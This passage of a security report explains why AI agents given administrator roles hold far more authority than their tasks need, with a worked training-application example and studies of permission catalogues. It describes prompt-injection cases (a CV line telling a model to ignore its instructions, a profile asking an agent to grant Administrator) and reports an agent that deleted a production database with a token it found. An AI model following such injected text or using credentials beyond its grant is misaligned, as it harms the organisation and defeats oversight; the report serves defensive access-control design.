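# Least privilege for AI agents in applications that offer only administrator roles

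## What does least privilege mean for an AI agent?

Least privilege is the computer security principle that a person or program should have only the permissions its task needs. The principle is hard to apply when a company gives a narrow job to an AI agent (a system in which a language model plans steps and carries them out by calling tools or operating software) in an application that has only User and Administrator accounts. For example, an agent whose job is to close the accounts of people who have left the company must be an Administrator, because a User cannot close anyone else's account. The agent can then also create accounts, change other people's permissions and delete records, which its job does not require.

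### The principle and where it comes from

The usual wording of the principle comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), in which Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle is useful even when there is no attacker. It also leaves investigators with fewer programs to audit if someone has misused a privilege.

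The paper gives an airline example in which permissions match a job down to single operations. A human reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. He cannot print the list of everyone with a booking, because the airline wants the right level of management to review requests for that list, such as one from the police. Nobody can set permissions this precisely in an application that offers only User and Administrator roles.

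Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles, complete mediation, matters nearly as much here. It means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and its designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. The principle also covers any limit that a company adds from outside the application. If the company puts a gateway (a program that checks requests) between the agent and the application, but the agent can also reach the application another way, the gateway's rules apply only to requests that pass through it.

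Saltzer and Schroeder thought principles like these two "serve best as warnings", not as absolute rules: when a design violates one, somebody should review it and make sure any resulting trouble is accounted for or unimportant. By that standard, somebody has to justify giving an agent an administrator's account, and sometimes they can, for instance on a test system with nothing of value in it.

### Roles

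Business applications commonly use role-based access control to decide who may do what. Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn (1995), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set out the central idea that administrators attach permissions to roles and make users members of those roles. Users get permissions only through roles. NIST's FAQ on the model calls a role "essentially a collection of permissions". The model is attractive mostly because it simplifies administration. Users and permissions are numerous and change quickly, while roles stay fairly stable, so an organisation has less to manage and review.

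Ravi Sandhu and co-authors, writing in 1996, traced the concept to the multi-user systems of the 1970s and described roles as something an organisation creates for its various job functions. A job function covers much more than a task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that organisations accept this because, although separate permissions for each task had been the ideal since 1975, no one could give a person new permissions every time the work changed. So an office worker gets permissions for the whole job and doesn't use most of them for most of the day.

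In this report, a technical role is a set of permissions that an application defines and enforces, such as User or Administrator. A business task is work the organisation wants done, such as closing the accounts of people who have left. A technical role is coarse when nobody can divide it finely enough to match a single business task.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) points out that role-based access control assumes code running under a role will behave as expected for that role. A script that closes accounts on a fixed schedule may have an administrator's rights, but it performs the same few operations every night, and anyone can read the script to see which ones. An agent, in the paper's phrase, "writes what the role means", because it chooses and combines its operations as it runs.

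### Tool calls and credentials

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe agents as models that call tools in a loop until they finish a task that a user has set in ordinary language. For each tool call, the surrounding software describes the available tools to the model. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The software then executes the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads before choosing its next step. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, define a tool call broadly as any request from the model that makes an outside system read, write, send or compute something, including low-risk reads. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard by which agents discover and call tools.

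The application checks the agent's credential, which is the password, key, token or logged-in session that lets the agent act under a role. It has no information about the model. A token is a string of characters that the application issues and that software presents with its requests, usually in place of a password. Many tokens carry scopes, which are named limits on the operations the token allows. The credential may belong to a person, in which case the agent acts on that person's behalf, or to a service account, which is an account that belongs to a program.

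Surapani and colleagues also separate authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether the request is allowed. Identifying the agent that made a request does not show that anyone wanted the agent to make it. An application with two roles can authenticate an agent correctly and still authorize many actions unrelated to its task.

A credential's authority footprint is the set of operations it lets its holder perform. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub, a service where programmers store code in repositories. A user connects a coding assistant with an older type of token that carries a scope called "repo". GitHub's MCP server then gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on every repository the user can access. The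 user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which takes only two read-only tools on that repository. GitHub enforces the scope, but the scope allows far more than the task requires.

### The confused deputy

Even a well-written program can do harm if it has more authority than it needs. The standard example is in Hardy's 1988 paper. *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users ran the compiler from a system directory, SYSX, and could name a file to receive debugging output. Hardy's colleagues had also set the compiler to collect statistics in a file in SYSX, so they gave it permission to write files in that directory. The company kept its billing information there too. A user learned the name of the billing file and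 gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing file, and the billing information was lost.

The operating system did check the request, and the check passed because the compiler had the right to write in SYSX. Hardy explained that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the user who had started it and its own licence, and had no way to specify which it meant to use for which file. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this kind of authority ambient, meaning that it is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone allowed through. An agent logged in as an administrator is in much the same position. The operations it requests succeed because of the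 account's permissions, regardless of who wanted them done.

Two details of the story carry over to agents. The first is that the code for writing debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when they added the licence. Similarly, an agent that has worked safely under a User account can become dangerous when somebody promotes the account, even if the agent itself hasn't changed.

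The compiler's licence also breached least privilege, because it covered a whole directory when the compiler needed only one file. A narrower grant would have protected the billing records, but a user could still have named the statistics file, which Hardy notes must be protected too. Least privilege therefore limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but preventing the confusion requires some other remedy.

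### Prompt injection

Almost any text can mislead an agent, not just a file name like the one that misled the compiler. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV instructing the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This is indirect prompt injection, because the candidate has no direct access to the system and only writes something that the system will later process.

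The title refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this because a database can handle commands and data separately, so they can write queries in which nothing a visitor types counts as a command. A language model has no such division. It receives one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks there is a good chance the problem will never be fully fixed. The advice that follows is to judge the impact of an attack by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For an agent with an administrator's credential and general-purpose tools, that is nearly everything an administrator can do.

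Surapani and colleagues describe the same problem in access-control terms, as content from an untrusted source gaining the authority of the person who set the task. As at Tymshare, the application may not detect anything irregular, because the credential is valid and the role permits the operation.

The word "wrongly" matters in the definition because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, agents sometimes have to take instructions from what they read. Tool documentation, for example, is meant to change what an agent does. An agent asked to summarise an issue in a project tracker may find that it depends on another issue, and sensibly summarise both. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a useful adjustment from an attack by where the text came from and how far it changes the task, but the origin of an instruction is hard to assess in current systems.

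### Why an agent is harder to fit than a program

Somebody can usually work out in advance what permissions an ordinary program will need. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with Android apps. An app has a fixed set of purposes. Its developer picks permissions from a list, and a reviewer can examine the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent has no developer to choose its permissions this way and no fixed code to examine, only a plain-language request that may change during the task.

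Their example is a request to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, another code-hosting service, that the work is done. As an access policy, this means the agent may open issue 745, write in its comment box, and access nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. The user didn't write that policy and probably never would. The user then asks the agent to summarise the issue, so it no longer needs permission to write. Wiping the agent's working context and deriving a new policy would be secure, but would discard what the agent has already gathered. If the agent keeps its context, its permissions have to be revised while that context already contains text from strangers.

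The permissions an agent needs also change during a task, when a step reveals an unforeseen subgoal. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that one set of permissions large enough for everything an agent might have to do will often exceed what any particular task requires. Their coding assistant first reads issues, then has to change code to fix a failing build, and may then need a different repository. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes such changes in the principle, stating that an agent's capabilities should be the minimum for "its current task and context" and that their scope should adjust as the task evolves. *SkillScope* (2026), which studies the packaged instructions and code that agents load as "skills", shows why a fixed list of forbidden actions would not be enough, since whether an action is excessive depends on the task. Collecting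 details of the user's machine and sending them off in a report is legitimate if the user asked for such a report but excessive otherwise.

Even a correct list of permissions can be misleading about risk. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that because agents chain actions together and hand work to one another, permissions that look harmless individually may combine into a risk that reviewing them one by one would miss. An agent with no access to sensitive data may also be able to approve someone else's access to it. This is relevant to an agent that manages accounts, since approving access is a normal part of its work.

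*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, by contrast, argues that organisations settled for roles because of a human limitation, which agents remove because their tasks arrive as machine-readable text and software can compute the permissions when it assigns the work. That seems right in principle, although permissions are harder to compute for requests as loose as the GitLab one. The argument also assumes that the application offers narrow permissions. If the only choices are User and Administrator, the agent still gets an Administrator account, even when the software correctly calculates that it needs only two operations.

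## How does an agent come to hold an administrator's power?

An agent can end up with an administrator's power without anyone deciding that it needs that much. The following invented example shows how.

A company uses a training application to assign courses to its staff and record who has passed. The application has 4,000 accounts and two roles. A User can take courses and edit their own profile. An Administrator can perform 80 operations, such as creating accounts, deactivating them, resetting passwords, changing roles, editing results and exporting everyone's records. Five people leave the company each week, and the company wants an agent to deactivate their accounts.

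### From the task to the role

The agent's task is to look up and deactivate the accounts of this week's leavers. The application lets only Administrators deactivate accounts, so someone in IT creates or borrows an Administrator credential and stores it where the agent's software can use it. From then on, the application will accept any of the 80 operations from the agent, on any of the 4,000 accounts.

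Each of these steps is reasonable given the one before it, but the application checks only the agent's role and receives no information about its task. When the agent asks to deactivate account 2117, the application looks up the role behind the credential, finds that Administrators may deactivate accounts, and deactivates the account. It has no list of leavers, so it cannot determine whether account 2117 belongs to someone who left on Friday or to the finance director.

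The task doesn't fully determine the operations either. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that permission for one way of reaching a goal need not cover another. The agent in the training application could deactivate five accounts one at a time. If the application has an import function, the agent could instead export the whole staff list, remove the leavers and upload the result over all 4,000 accounts. Both methods finish the task and the Administrator role permits both, but the company probably had only the first in mind. A successful result therefore doesn't prove that the agent stayed within what the user authorised.

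Borrowing an existing account also saves work. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals. In the survey, 23% said it takes one to three days to set up and maintain authentication for a typical agent, and 20% said four to ten. Baron suggests that shared accounts and inherited permissions become practical shortcuts when proper authentication takes days. Just over half of the respondents said their agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system, and only 18% said an agent's own permissions typically determine its access. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the figures are a rough guide at best.

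### Four ways to get the credential

The credential can reach the agent by four routes, which differ in whose permissions apply and in what the application's log shows afterwards.

| Route | Whose permissions apply | What the application's log usually records |
|---|---|---|
| A user's delegated token | The user's, within any scopes on the token | The user, and also the agent if the token names it and the application records that |
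| A shared service account | The service account's | The service account, but not the person who gave the instruction |
| A logged-in session | Those of the person who logged in | That person |
| A credential the agent finds | Those of the account it belongs to | That account, whose owner may not know about the agent |

A delegated token lets the agent act for a particular user. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) sums up the rule as "agent inherits, never exceeds". If an HR assistant with a User account authorises the agent, the training application will refuse the agent's requests to deactivate anyone. *Setting Permissions for AI Agents* (2025), a guide from Oso, which sells authorisation software, recommends delegation partly because the application applies the user's current permissions, so the agent loses access when the user does.

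That protection is much weaker when the roles are coarse. Someone who can deactivate accounts has to authorise the agent, and in the training application that person is an Administrator. Unless the application offers a scope for deactivation alone, the token also lets the agent do everything else an Administrator can do.

Even a suitable scope would leave gaps. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that in standard delegation, the system decides at the time it issues a token whether a particular program may act for a particular user on a particular resource. That decision doesn't control which permitted operations the agent combines, so a token for reading documents and sending email also allows the agent to email a confidential document to an outsider. The token's permissions also stay the same regardless of what the agent has already done. In the training application, a token that permits deactivation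 would still work after the agent had deactivated 599 accounts.

The log's contents depend on how the delegation works. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) distinguishes impersonation, where the agent's requests look exactly like the user's, from true delegation, where the credential identifies both the user and the agent. One common token format has an "act" (actor) claim that names whoever is acting for the user. South writes that today's systems often log an agent's calls as if the user had made them.

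Some identity systems record whether an agent was involved in an event. Microsoft documents an "agentType" field for this in the audit logs of Entra, its identity service. The field can help only if the company has given the agent its own identity, and Entra's log is separate from the training application's log. An agent using an employee's ordinary login would presumably appear in both logs as the employee.

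An agent that uses a shared service account has that account's permissions regardless of who asked for the work. In the training application, an intern who can message the agent can therefore cause operations that the intern's own account would never permit. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* treats this as a confused deputy problem. It has the gateway check that the person may act through the service account before attaching the credential, and record both identities in its audit log. Without the person's identity, the log would show only that the service account deactivated someone.

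According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), developers commonly create long-lived credentials for service accounts, embed them in configuration files and grant them permanent permissions that nobody reviews. Agents make this worse, partly because they can delegate to other agents. In Baron's survey, where respondents could give several answers, 43% said their agents use shared or generic service accounts.

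An agent that operates a browser in which an administrator is logged in needs no separate grant of access. After login, the browser holds a small piece of data that it sends with every request, and the application accepts those requests as the administrator's, even when the agent makes them. Scopes don't restrict the agent, because they limit tokens and the agent is using the ordinary web pages. If the administrator logged in through single sign-on, which opens several applications with one login, the agent may be able to reach the other applications too.

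When an agent works through a person's session, the log records its actions as that person's. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes an action an agent takes with a person's credential as "indistinguishable, in every downstream log" from that person's own. This is a fair description of a borrowed session, but it is a little too strong as a general rule, since a delegated token can name the agent and a burst of requests at three in the morning may reveal it. In Baron's survey, 31% of respondents said their agents operate under a human user's identity.

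The last route is for the agent to find a credential that nobody decided to give it. Passwords and keys sit in scripts, configuration files and old messages, and an agent that can read files may come across one. Surapani and colleagues describe a static key as a secret for which "possession suffices", because the application cannot distinguish the program that should have the key from anything else that presents it. An agent that can't deactivate an account with its own credential might find an Administrator key in a colleague's backup script and try that. The log would then point investigators to the backup script. The agent that deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, used a token it had found.

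A company can't work out an agent's power from the credentials it deliberately issued, because the agent may be able to reach others. Parkinson and colleagues count as an agent's power everything it can cause to happen "directly or through a credential or tool server in its reach". By that standard, an agent with a User account has an Administrator's power if it has access to a folder containing an Administrator's key.

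Companies often can't work out afterwards who did what. Only 32% of Baron's respondents said they could very clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. The other 68% includes everyone who chose a weaker answer than "very clearly", so the survey's summary overstates the result when it describes them as organisations that "cannot clearly distinguish" the two. Under a March 2026 draft at the IETF (2026), an internet standards body, systems would pass on the user's context when an agent acts for someone, use it in authorization decisions and record it in the audit trail. An application that checks only for the User or Administrator role would need changes before it could use that context.

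### How large is the excess?

The gap between the role and the task can be expressed with a little set notation. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, starts from a grant F, which is a set of permissions. For each permission s in F, let M(s) be the set of operations that s allows. The authority footprint of the grant is the union of these sets:

A(F) = ⋃ M(s), taken over every s in F

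A task T is also a set of operations. The grant is sufficient for the task when T ⊆ A(F), that is, when the footprint contains every operation the task requires. The excess is A(F) \ T, the operations in the footprint that the task does not need. Xu calls the footprint the grant's "blast radius" because it determines how much damage someone could do with the credential.

If a grant of permissions is sufficient for a task, any broader grant is sufficient too. In testing, an agent with too little authority fails and someone notices, but an agent with far too much completes its work normally, so nobody has a reason to check its permissions.

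Xu counts operations, while Parkinson and colleagues count pairs of an operation and a resource. Pairs suit the training application better because deactivating a leaver and deactivating the finance director are the same operation on different accounts. The agent needs two operations on five accounts each week, so T contains 2 × 5 = 10 pairs. The Administrator role allows 80 operations on 4,000 accounts, so A(F) contains 80 × 4,000 = 320,000 pairs. The footprint is 32,000 times as large as the task, and the excess is 319,990 pairs.

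The calculation is simplified in three ways. It treats every operation as acting on accounts, though a real application would also have operations on courses, results and settings. It counts every pair equally, although exporting someone's records is more serious than reading their name. It also covers only one week. If the company issues the credential for a year, about 260 people will leave in that time and the task will grow to 520 pairs, so the footprint will be about 615 times as large as the task. But nobody could write a grant limited to those pairs in January, because nobody would know yet who the 260 will be.

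The ratio is the product of two factors, because the role allows 40 times as many operations as the agent needs and covers 800 times as many accounts. Suppose the vendor added an "Account Closer" role with only the two necessary operations. The agent could no longer change roles or export records, which would be a large improvement, but it could still deactivate every account in the company. It would hold 2 × 4,000 = 8,000 operation-account pairs, or 800 times what it needs. Limiting the agent to this week's five accounts but keeping all 80 operations would leave 400 pairs. A close fit needs both limits, and the account limit has to change every week. Measurements of real permissions also find large excesses, though no single ratio applies to all applications.

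Under these definitions, an access review might not catch the problem. The User role is insufficient for this task, so an auditor who asks whether the agent has the lowest sufficient role the application offers will correctly conclude that Administrator is that role.

### Why a human administrator is less exposed

A person and an agent with the same role have the same access, but they differ in how much of it they are likely to use and how easily someone else can get them to use it.

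An agent can also act much faster than a person working by hand. If an administrator needs 30 seconds to deactivate an account, deactivating all 4,000 would take more than 33 hours, and colleagues locked out of their courses would complain long before the end. An agent that writes a script to send ten requests a second would finish in under seven minutes. A bulk deactivation button would let the person go just as fast, but the person would have to make a single, conspicuous choice to press it.

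Agents also handle more data than people do. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) observe in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that a person opens a record through an interface and chooses what to carry elsewhere, whereas an agent can load every record it can reach directly into the model's context. An agent looking for five leavers among 4,000 profiles might retrieve them all because one large request is simpler than five small ones, and every profile is then in the context when it next writes an email or calls another tool.

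Judgement is harder to measure. If HR's list contains 400 names instead of the usual five, an experienced administrator will probably telephone HR before changing anything. An agent may also stop and ask, but the application doesn't require it to. People also have a reason to be careful, because they can lose their jobs. Parkinson and colleagues point out that some older schemes for limiting access relied on employees wanting to avoid an audit. An agent "has no fear of audit", so they conclude that its limits must be enforced.

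A refusal can also prompt an agent to keep trying. Oswal and Cadeddu write that a person reads the error message and stops, while the agent that "retries hardest" is the one facing an action the system can't permit. They give this as a reason for a design choice, not as a measurement, and many people do look for a way around an error. But an agent can make hundreds of attempts in the time a person takes to make a few, and one of those attempts may use a credential the agent has found.

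The most important difference is the agent's exposure to prompt injection. In the training application, Users can edit their own profiles, and the agent reads a profile when it looks up an account. An employee about to leave could add a sentence to their profile saying that the account is a duplicate and that the correct procedure is to make another account an Administrator. If the agent follows this instruction, someone with a User account has performed an operation that the application reserves for Administrators, and every permission check has passed. People fall for false instructions too, as phishing emails show, but a human administrator doesn't usually treat a profile field as a source of instructions.

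### If a trusted employee already has this role

One might object that none of this adds any power, because the company already trusts an employee with the Administrator role, and A(F) does not change if the agent acts with her delegated token.

The objection is right about the footprint, which may be enough if the company can reverse every operation. The employee isn't a perfect alternative either, since a tired administrator can deactivate the wrong person.

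The company trusted the employee herself, but her credential passes only her permissions to the agent. Parkinson and colleagues note that excess authority persists in organisations because the people who hold it never use most of it. Years without an incident therefore show that this employee left nearly all of her 320,000 pairs unused. They are weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it chooses its operations afresh each time and reads text written by anyone with a profile.

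The objection also assumes that the employee is still involved. If the agent uses a shared service account, everyone who can give it instructions gains some influence over the Administrator role, including people the company never chose to trust with it. If the agent uses the employee's logged-in session, she becomes answerable for actions she didn't take and may not be able to disown.

As with prompt injection, the worst case is a better basis for the decision. The company can check which of the 80 operations it could undo. Reactivating an account takes a moment, but nobody can recall an export of 4,000 people's records once it has left the company, and the employee's good character doesn't prevent the agent from making one.

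## How far do application roles exceed what a task needs, and why?

The training application is an extreme case, with only two roles for 80 operations. Some large platforms offer hundreds of permissions, but in measurements of those platforms, people and programs also had far more access than their work required. Most of the causes are older than AI agents, and some were sensible choices when people did all the work.

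### Why roles are broad

NIST's archived guide *Role Based Access Control RBAC* explains that organisations build roles around jobs, so each role has to cover every operation the job involves. A bank teller takes deposits, pays out withdrawals and corrects customers' addresses, so the teller's role must allow all three. Nobody creates a role just for correcting addresses, because no employee spends the whole day on it, although an agent may do nothing else.

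Broad roles also suit the managers who approve access. In RTI International's survey for NIST's *Economic Analysis of Role-Based Access Control* (2010), 84% of respondents who used roles said roles had made their access policy more efficient to maintain. One respondent wanted roles because business managers could understand them, unlike the names of individual mainframe transactions. A branch manager can sensibly approve the role "Teller" for a new employee, but probably not a list of 60 operation codes.

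Customers often let the vendor decide what each role can do. In the same survey, 78% used the roles that came with their applications. Respondents also complained that some older systems lacked authorization levels fine enough for roles to work, and customers usually can't add them.

Defining roles is expensive too. NIST put the average cost of introducing them at about $241 per employee. About $202 of that paid for the time IT and business managers spent designing policies and matching permissions and people to roles. The typical project took around 18 months. For some users and permissions, defining and maintaining a role would always cost more than it was worth.

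Companies have incentives to give employees too much access. As with agents, somebody soon notices when an employee has too little access, but not when the employee has too much. For a hypothetical financial company with 10,000 employees, NIST estimated that granting access more efficiently would save about $24,000 a year in IT labour and nearly $300,000 in employees' lost working time. These estimates are from 2009 and 2010, so they are better evidence of companies' motives than of what today's applications offer.

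Some software has also led people to use administrator accounts. *A Black-Box Tracing Technique to Identify Causes of Least-Privilege Incompatibilities* (2005), a paper by Microsoft researchers, describes Windows programs that failed unless the user was an Administrator. The error messages were often misleading, so people with ordinary accounts spent much longer on troubleshooting. There were also too many such programs to start each one conveniently from a separate Administrator account. It was easiest to use an Administrator account all the time.

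### Role explosion

The vendor of the training application would need 3,160 roles (80 × 79 / 2) to cover every possible task that uses two of the application's 80 operations. A customer with 4,000 accounts would then have nearly as many roles as accounts. Tasks with three operations would need another 82,160 roles. Most of these combinations are useless, but the vendor can't tell in advance which ones its customers will want.

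Limiting whose accounts each role covers multiplies the number of roles again. If a company has 20 departments and wants each role to work within one department, every role becomes 20 roles. Engineers call this role explosion. Somebody has to name each role, decide who gets it, check that the application still works for people who have it, and review it every year. When the vendor adds an operation, somebody has to decide which roles should include it. Companies adopted roles because they expected to need only a few and to change them rarely, and very narrow roles lose both advantages.

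A company could try using an algorithm to find a tidy set of roles. Crampton and colleagues' *Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining* (2024) distinguishes role engineering, in which people derive roles from business processes, from role mining, in which an algorithm derives them from the permissions that users already have. Suppose Ana can look up and deactivate accounts, Ben can look up accounts and export records, and Chloe can do all three. The company could define a role for each person, but two are enough if Chloe gets both: one for looking up and deactivating accounts, and one for looking up accounts and exporting records.

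The basic role mining problem is to find the smallest number of roles that gives every user exactly the permissions they had before. *Minimizing the Number of Roles in Bottom-Up Role-Mining using Maximal Biclique Enumeration* (2024) credits Vaidya and colleagues with proving that this is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the input. An equivalent problem uses a diagram with users on one side, permissions on the other and a line joining each user to each permission they have. A role is a block of users and permissions in which every user is joined to every permission, and the aim is to cover all the lines with as few blocks as possible. *Constrained Role Mining* (2012) proves that if the number of permissions in a role is capped, no fast algorithm can always come within a fixed multiple of the smallest number of roles, unless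 P = NP.

But NP-hardness is only a small part of why roles are coarse. It concerns the worst case, and researchers have developed many practical methods. Crampton and colleagues also cite a result that one well-known variant is "fixed-parameter tractable", meaning an exact algorithm can be fast if some feature of the input stays small.

Role mining treats existing permissions as correct, which is a more serious limitation for least privilege. If Ben is allowed to export records but has never exported one, the algorithm will still give him a role that lets him. Crampton and colleagues describe inexact versions in which the new roles can't add permissions, or can't remove them, but neither version checks whether Ben needs the permissions he has. Role mining also can't split what the application treats as a single permission. If everyone in the training application is either a User or an Administrator,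 the algorithm will find those two roles.

Another obstacle is theoretical. Xu cites a 2003 paper by Schneider as a formal argument that the minimum in least privilege is not computable in general. But a program can search for the smallest sufficient grant when a task is written out as a fixed list of operations and the vendor has published which permissions allow each one. Xu did this for nearly 29,000 tasks.

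### When there is no smallest grant

Xu used tables that Microsoft and Google publish for programmers. Microsoft's table covers Graph, the interface through which other software reaches an organisation's email, files, calendars and user directory. It has 22,305 entries, each pairing one of 919 permissions with an endpoint, the address where software sends a particular kind of request. Google's tables cover 23,852 methods, or operations that software can request, across 517 interfaces. They list the scopes that authorise each method, any one of which is enough. Nearly half the methods have more than one scope, and one has 73.

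For a given task, Xu's program lists the permissions that would allow each operation and finds the combinations, or grants, that cover the whole task without any unneeded permissions. It then compares the grants' authority footprints and discards any grant whose footprint includes all of another's and more. If one grant is left, it is the smallest for the task. If several are left, they form an antichain, meaning that no grant's footprint contains another's, and the task has no single smallest grant.

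For example, suppose the training application's vendor adds two permissions, "Manage accounts" and "Manage records". Both allow looking up and deactivating accounts, but "Manage accounts" also allows changing their roles, and "Manage records" also allows exporting records. The agent could do its work with either. Least privilege doesn't determine which one to give it, because the choice depends on whether the company is more worried about role changes or exports.

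Xu found no single smallest grant for 29.8% to 33.3% of the Graph tasks, depending on whether the software acts for a work user, for a personal user or on its own authority. The 33.3% figure comes from only 24 tasks. For Google, the share was 3.2% of 2,822 tasks, and Xu attributes the lower share to Google's finer scopes for each service.

Alternative grants for the same task can differ greatly in how much they allow. In each row of the table below, either grant is enough for the task, and each allows something the other doesn't.

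| Task | Reach of the narrower grant | Reach of the wider grant |
|---|---|---|
| List and create permission grants in Microsoft Graph | 11 endpoints | 355 endpoints |
| Edit a channel message in Microsoft Teams | 6 endpoints | 265 endpoints |
| Read project metadata in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service | 286 methods | 565 methods |
| Manage projects in Firebase, Google's platform for app developers | 248 methods | 12,247 methods |

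These are among the more striking cases. With each set of competing grants counted once, the widest grant in a set typically allowed 2.0 times as many operations as the narrowest on Google, and 3.1 or 3.6 times as many in the two main Graph modes. In one of those Graph modes, the widest grant allowed over ten times as many operations as the narrowest in more than a quarter of the sets.

Microsoft gives almost every permission a privilege level from 1 to 4, but the levels often don't show which of two permissions is narrower. Both permissions for creating grants are at level 4, even though one reaches 11 endpoints and the other reaches 32 times as many. In the two main modes, the level was the same for 67.4% and 74.4% of the pairs that Xu compared. It was also the same for about 61% of pairs in which one grant was smaller, so the main weakness is that four levels are too few. Microsoft's rating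 of the 11-endpoint permission may still be reasonable, since software that can create permission grants can give other software access to people's data. The level could fairly reflect the worst thing a permission allows while giving little indication of how much it allows.

Counting operations doesn't always settle which scope to grant, either. BigQuery's scope reaches 286 methods, 144 of which change something. The alternative, a read-only scope for all of Google's cloud platform, reaches 565 methods, and Xu counts 61 of them as changing something. (Xu infers this mostly from the type of web request, which is presumably why a read-only scope includes any changes at all.) A company worried about damage would choose the read-only scope, but one worried about leaks might prefer BigQuery's, which covers fewer services. Xu compared grants by number of operations, number of changes, number of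 services and whether they included administrative functions. Two of these measures gave opposite rankings for 28.7% of the competing pairs on Google, and for 15.7% and 23.4% in the two main Graph modes.

Vendors could remove these ties by adding permissions. If two grants with footprints A and B are both sufficient for a task T, then every operation in T belongs to both footprints, so

T ⊆ A ∩ B

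A new permission that allowed exactly the operations shared by A and B would be sufficient and smaller than either grant. For "manage accounts" and "manage records", it would allow only looking up and deactivating accounts, like the "Account Closer" role.

Vendors wouldn't always want to offer such a permission. Xu estimates that in 27.8% to 46.0% of the competing pairs, it would have to combine parts of services that the vendor's catalogue keeps separate. In another 5.2% to 12.7%, it would have to be both narrow in reach and limited in what it could change, and few catalogues offer anything like that. The remaining 41.3% to 66.9% fit neither of these harder cases, and Xu counts them all as needing only an ordinary intermediate permission within an area the catalogue already covers. Even the new permission might exceed the task, because A ∩ B can contain operations that T doesn't need.

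The main limitation of these results is that Xu generated the tasks from the tables. A Graph task is a group of 2 to 12 endpoints whose addresses begin the same way. Nobody observed agents or employees doing these tasks, so the percentages describe the vendors' catalogues, not how often a working agent has no single smallest grant. The tables also leave out limits that restrict a grant to particular resources, such as one mailbox or one folder. Xu argues that including these limits could only produce more ties.

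### What Microsoft 365 apps request

Software makers may request more permissions than they need even when narrower ones exist. In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) studied the permissions that outside apps request when an organisation connects them to Microsoft 365. They found more than 8,000 apps but could get both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. For some of the rest, the permissions become visible only after installation, so an administrator who wants to compare two apps may have to install both.

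The apps requested between 1 and 32 permissions each. Permissions come in three kinds, which give very different levels of access. Delegated permissions limit the app to the signed-in user's own access, while application permissions give it direct access across the whole organisation, with no user signed in. Resource-specific consent limits the app to a particular team or chat.

To judge whether an app was requesting too much, Longo and colleagues compared it with apps that do similar things. They used a language model to group the apps into 24 topics by their descriptions, and three statistical methods to find unusual sets of permissions within each topic. All three methods flagged the same 139 apps, or 13% of the total.

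Some of these requests are hard to explain. Officely, an app for booking desks, requested permission to add or remove people in any chat and delete any message across the organisation. Vacation Tracker, which manages employees' leave, could change every user's calendar and also requested permission to change mailbox settings, though neither power seems necessary for recording leave.

Other apps had a plausible reason for requesting a permission that was still too broad. Mindomo, a mind-mapping app, has to store its files somewhere, but it requested a permission that, according to Longo and colleagues, allows reading and writing all files in the organisation. This is a closer parallel to the agent that closes accounts, because the app does need part of what the permission allows.

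The method looks for unusual requests, so the 13% doesn't measure how many apps have excessive permissions. It misses excess that is common among similar apps. For example, two notification apps could read Teams conversations without a clear reason, but the method classified them as normal because many notification apps request the same access. It also flagged some apps for good practice, such as Brochesia, which helps field workers solve technical problems and stood out because it used only resource-specific permissions, which are rare.

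Longo and colleagues inspected eight of the flagged apps by hand and wrote that six had permissions that seemed excessive or hard to justify, but their own descriptions clearly support this for only four. Of the others, one app had too few permissions, two had suitably narrow ones, and one had broad permissions that its purpose could justify. The study also covers only the permissions that apps request, and doesn't show whether they use them.

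### What programs need

Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) measured permissions against need more directly in *Permissions on the Loose*, a study of 789 open-source applications for Amazon's Lambda service. Lambda runs small pieces of code, called functions, when something triggers them. Developers can give each function its own list of permitted operations on named resources, so the developers of these applications could have set very narrow limits.

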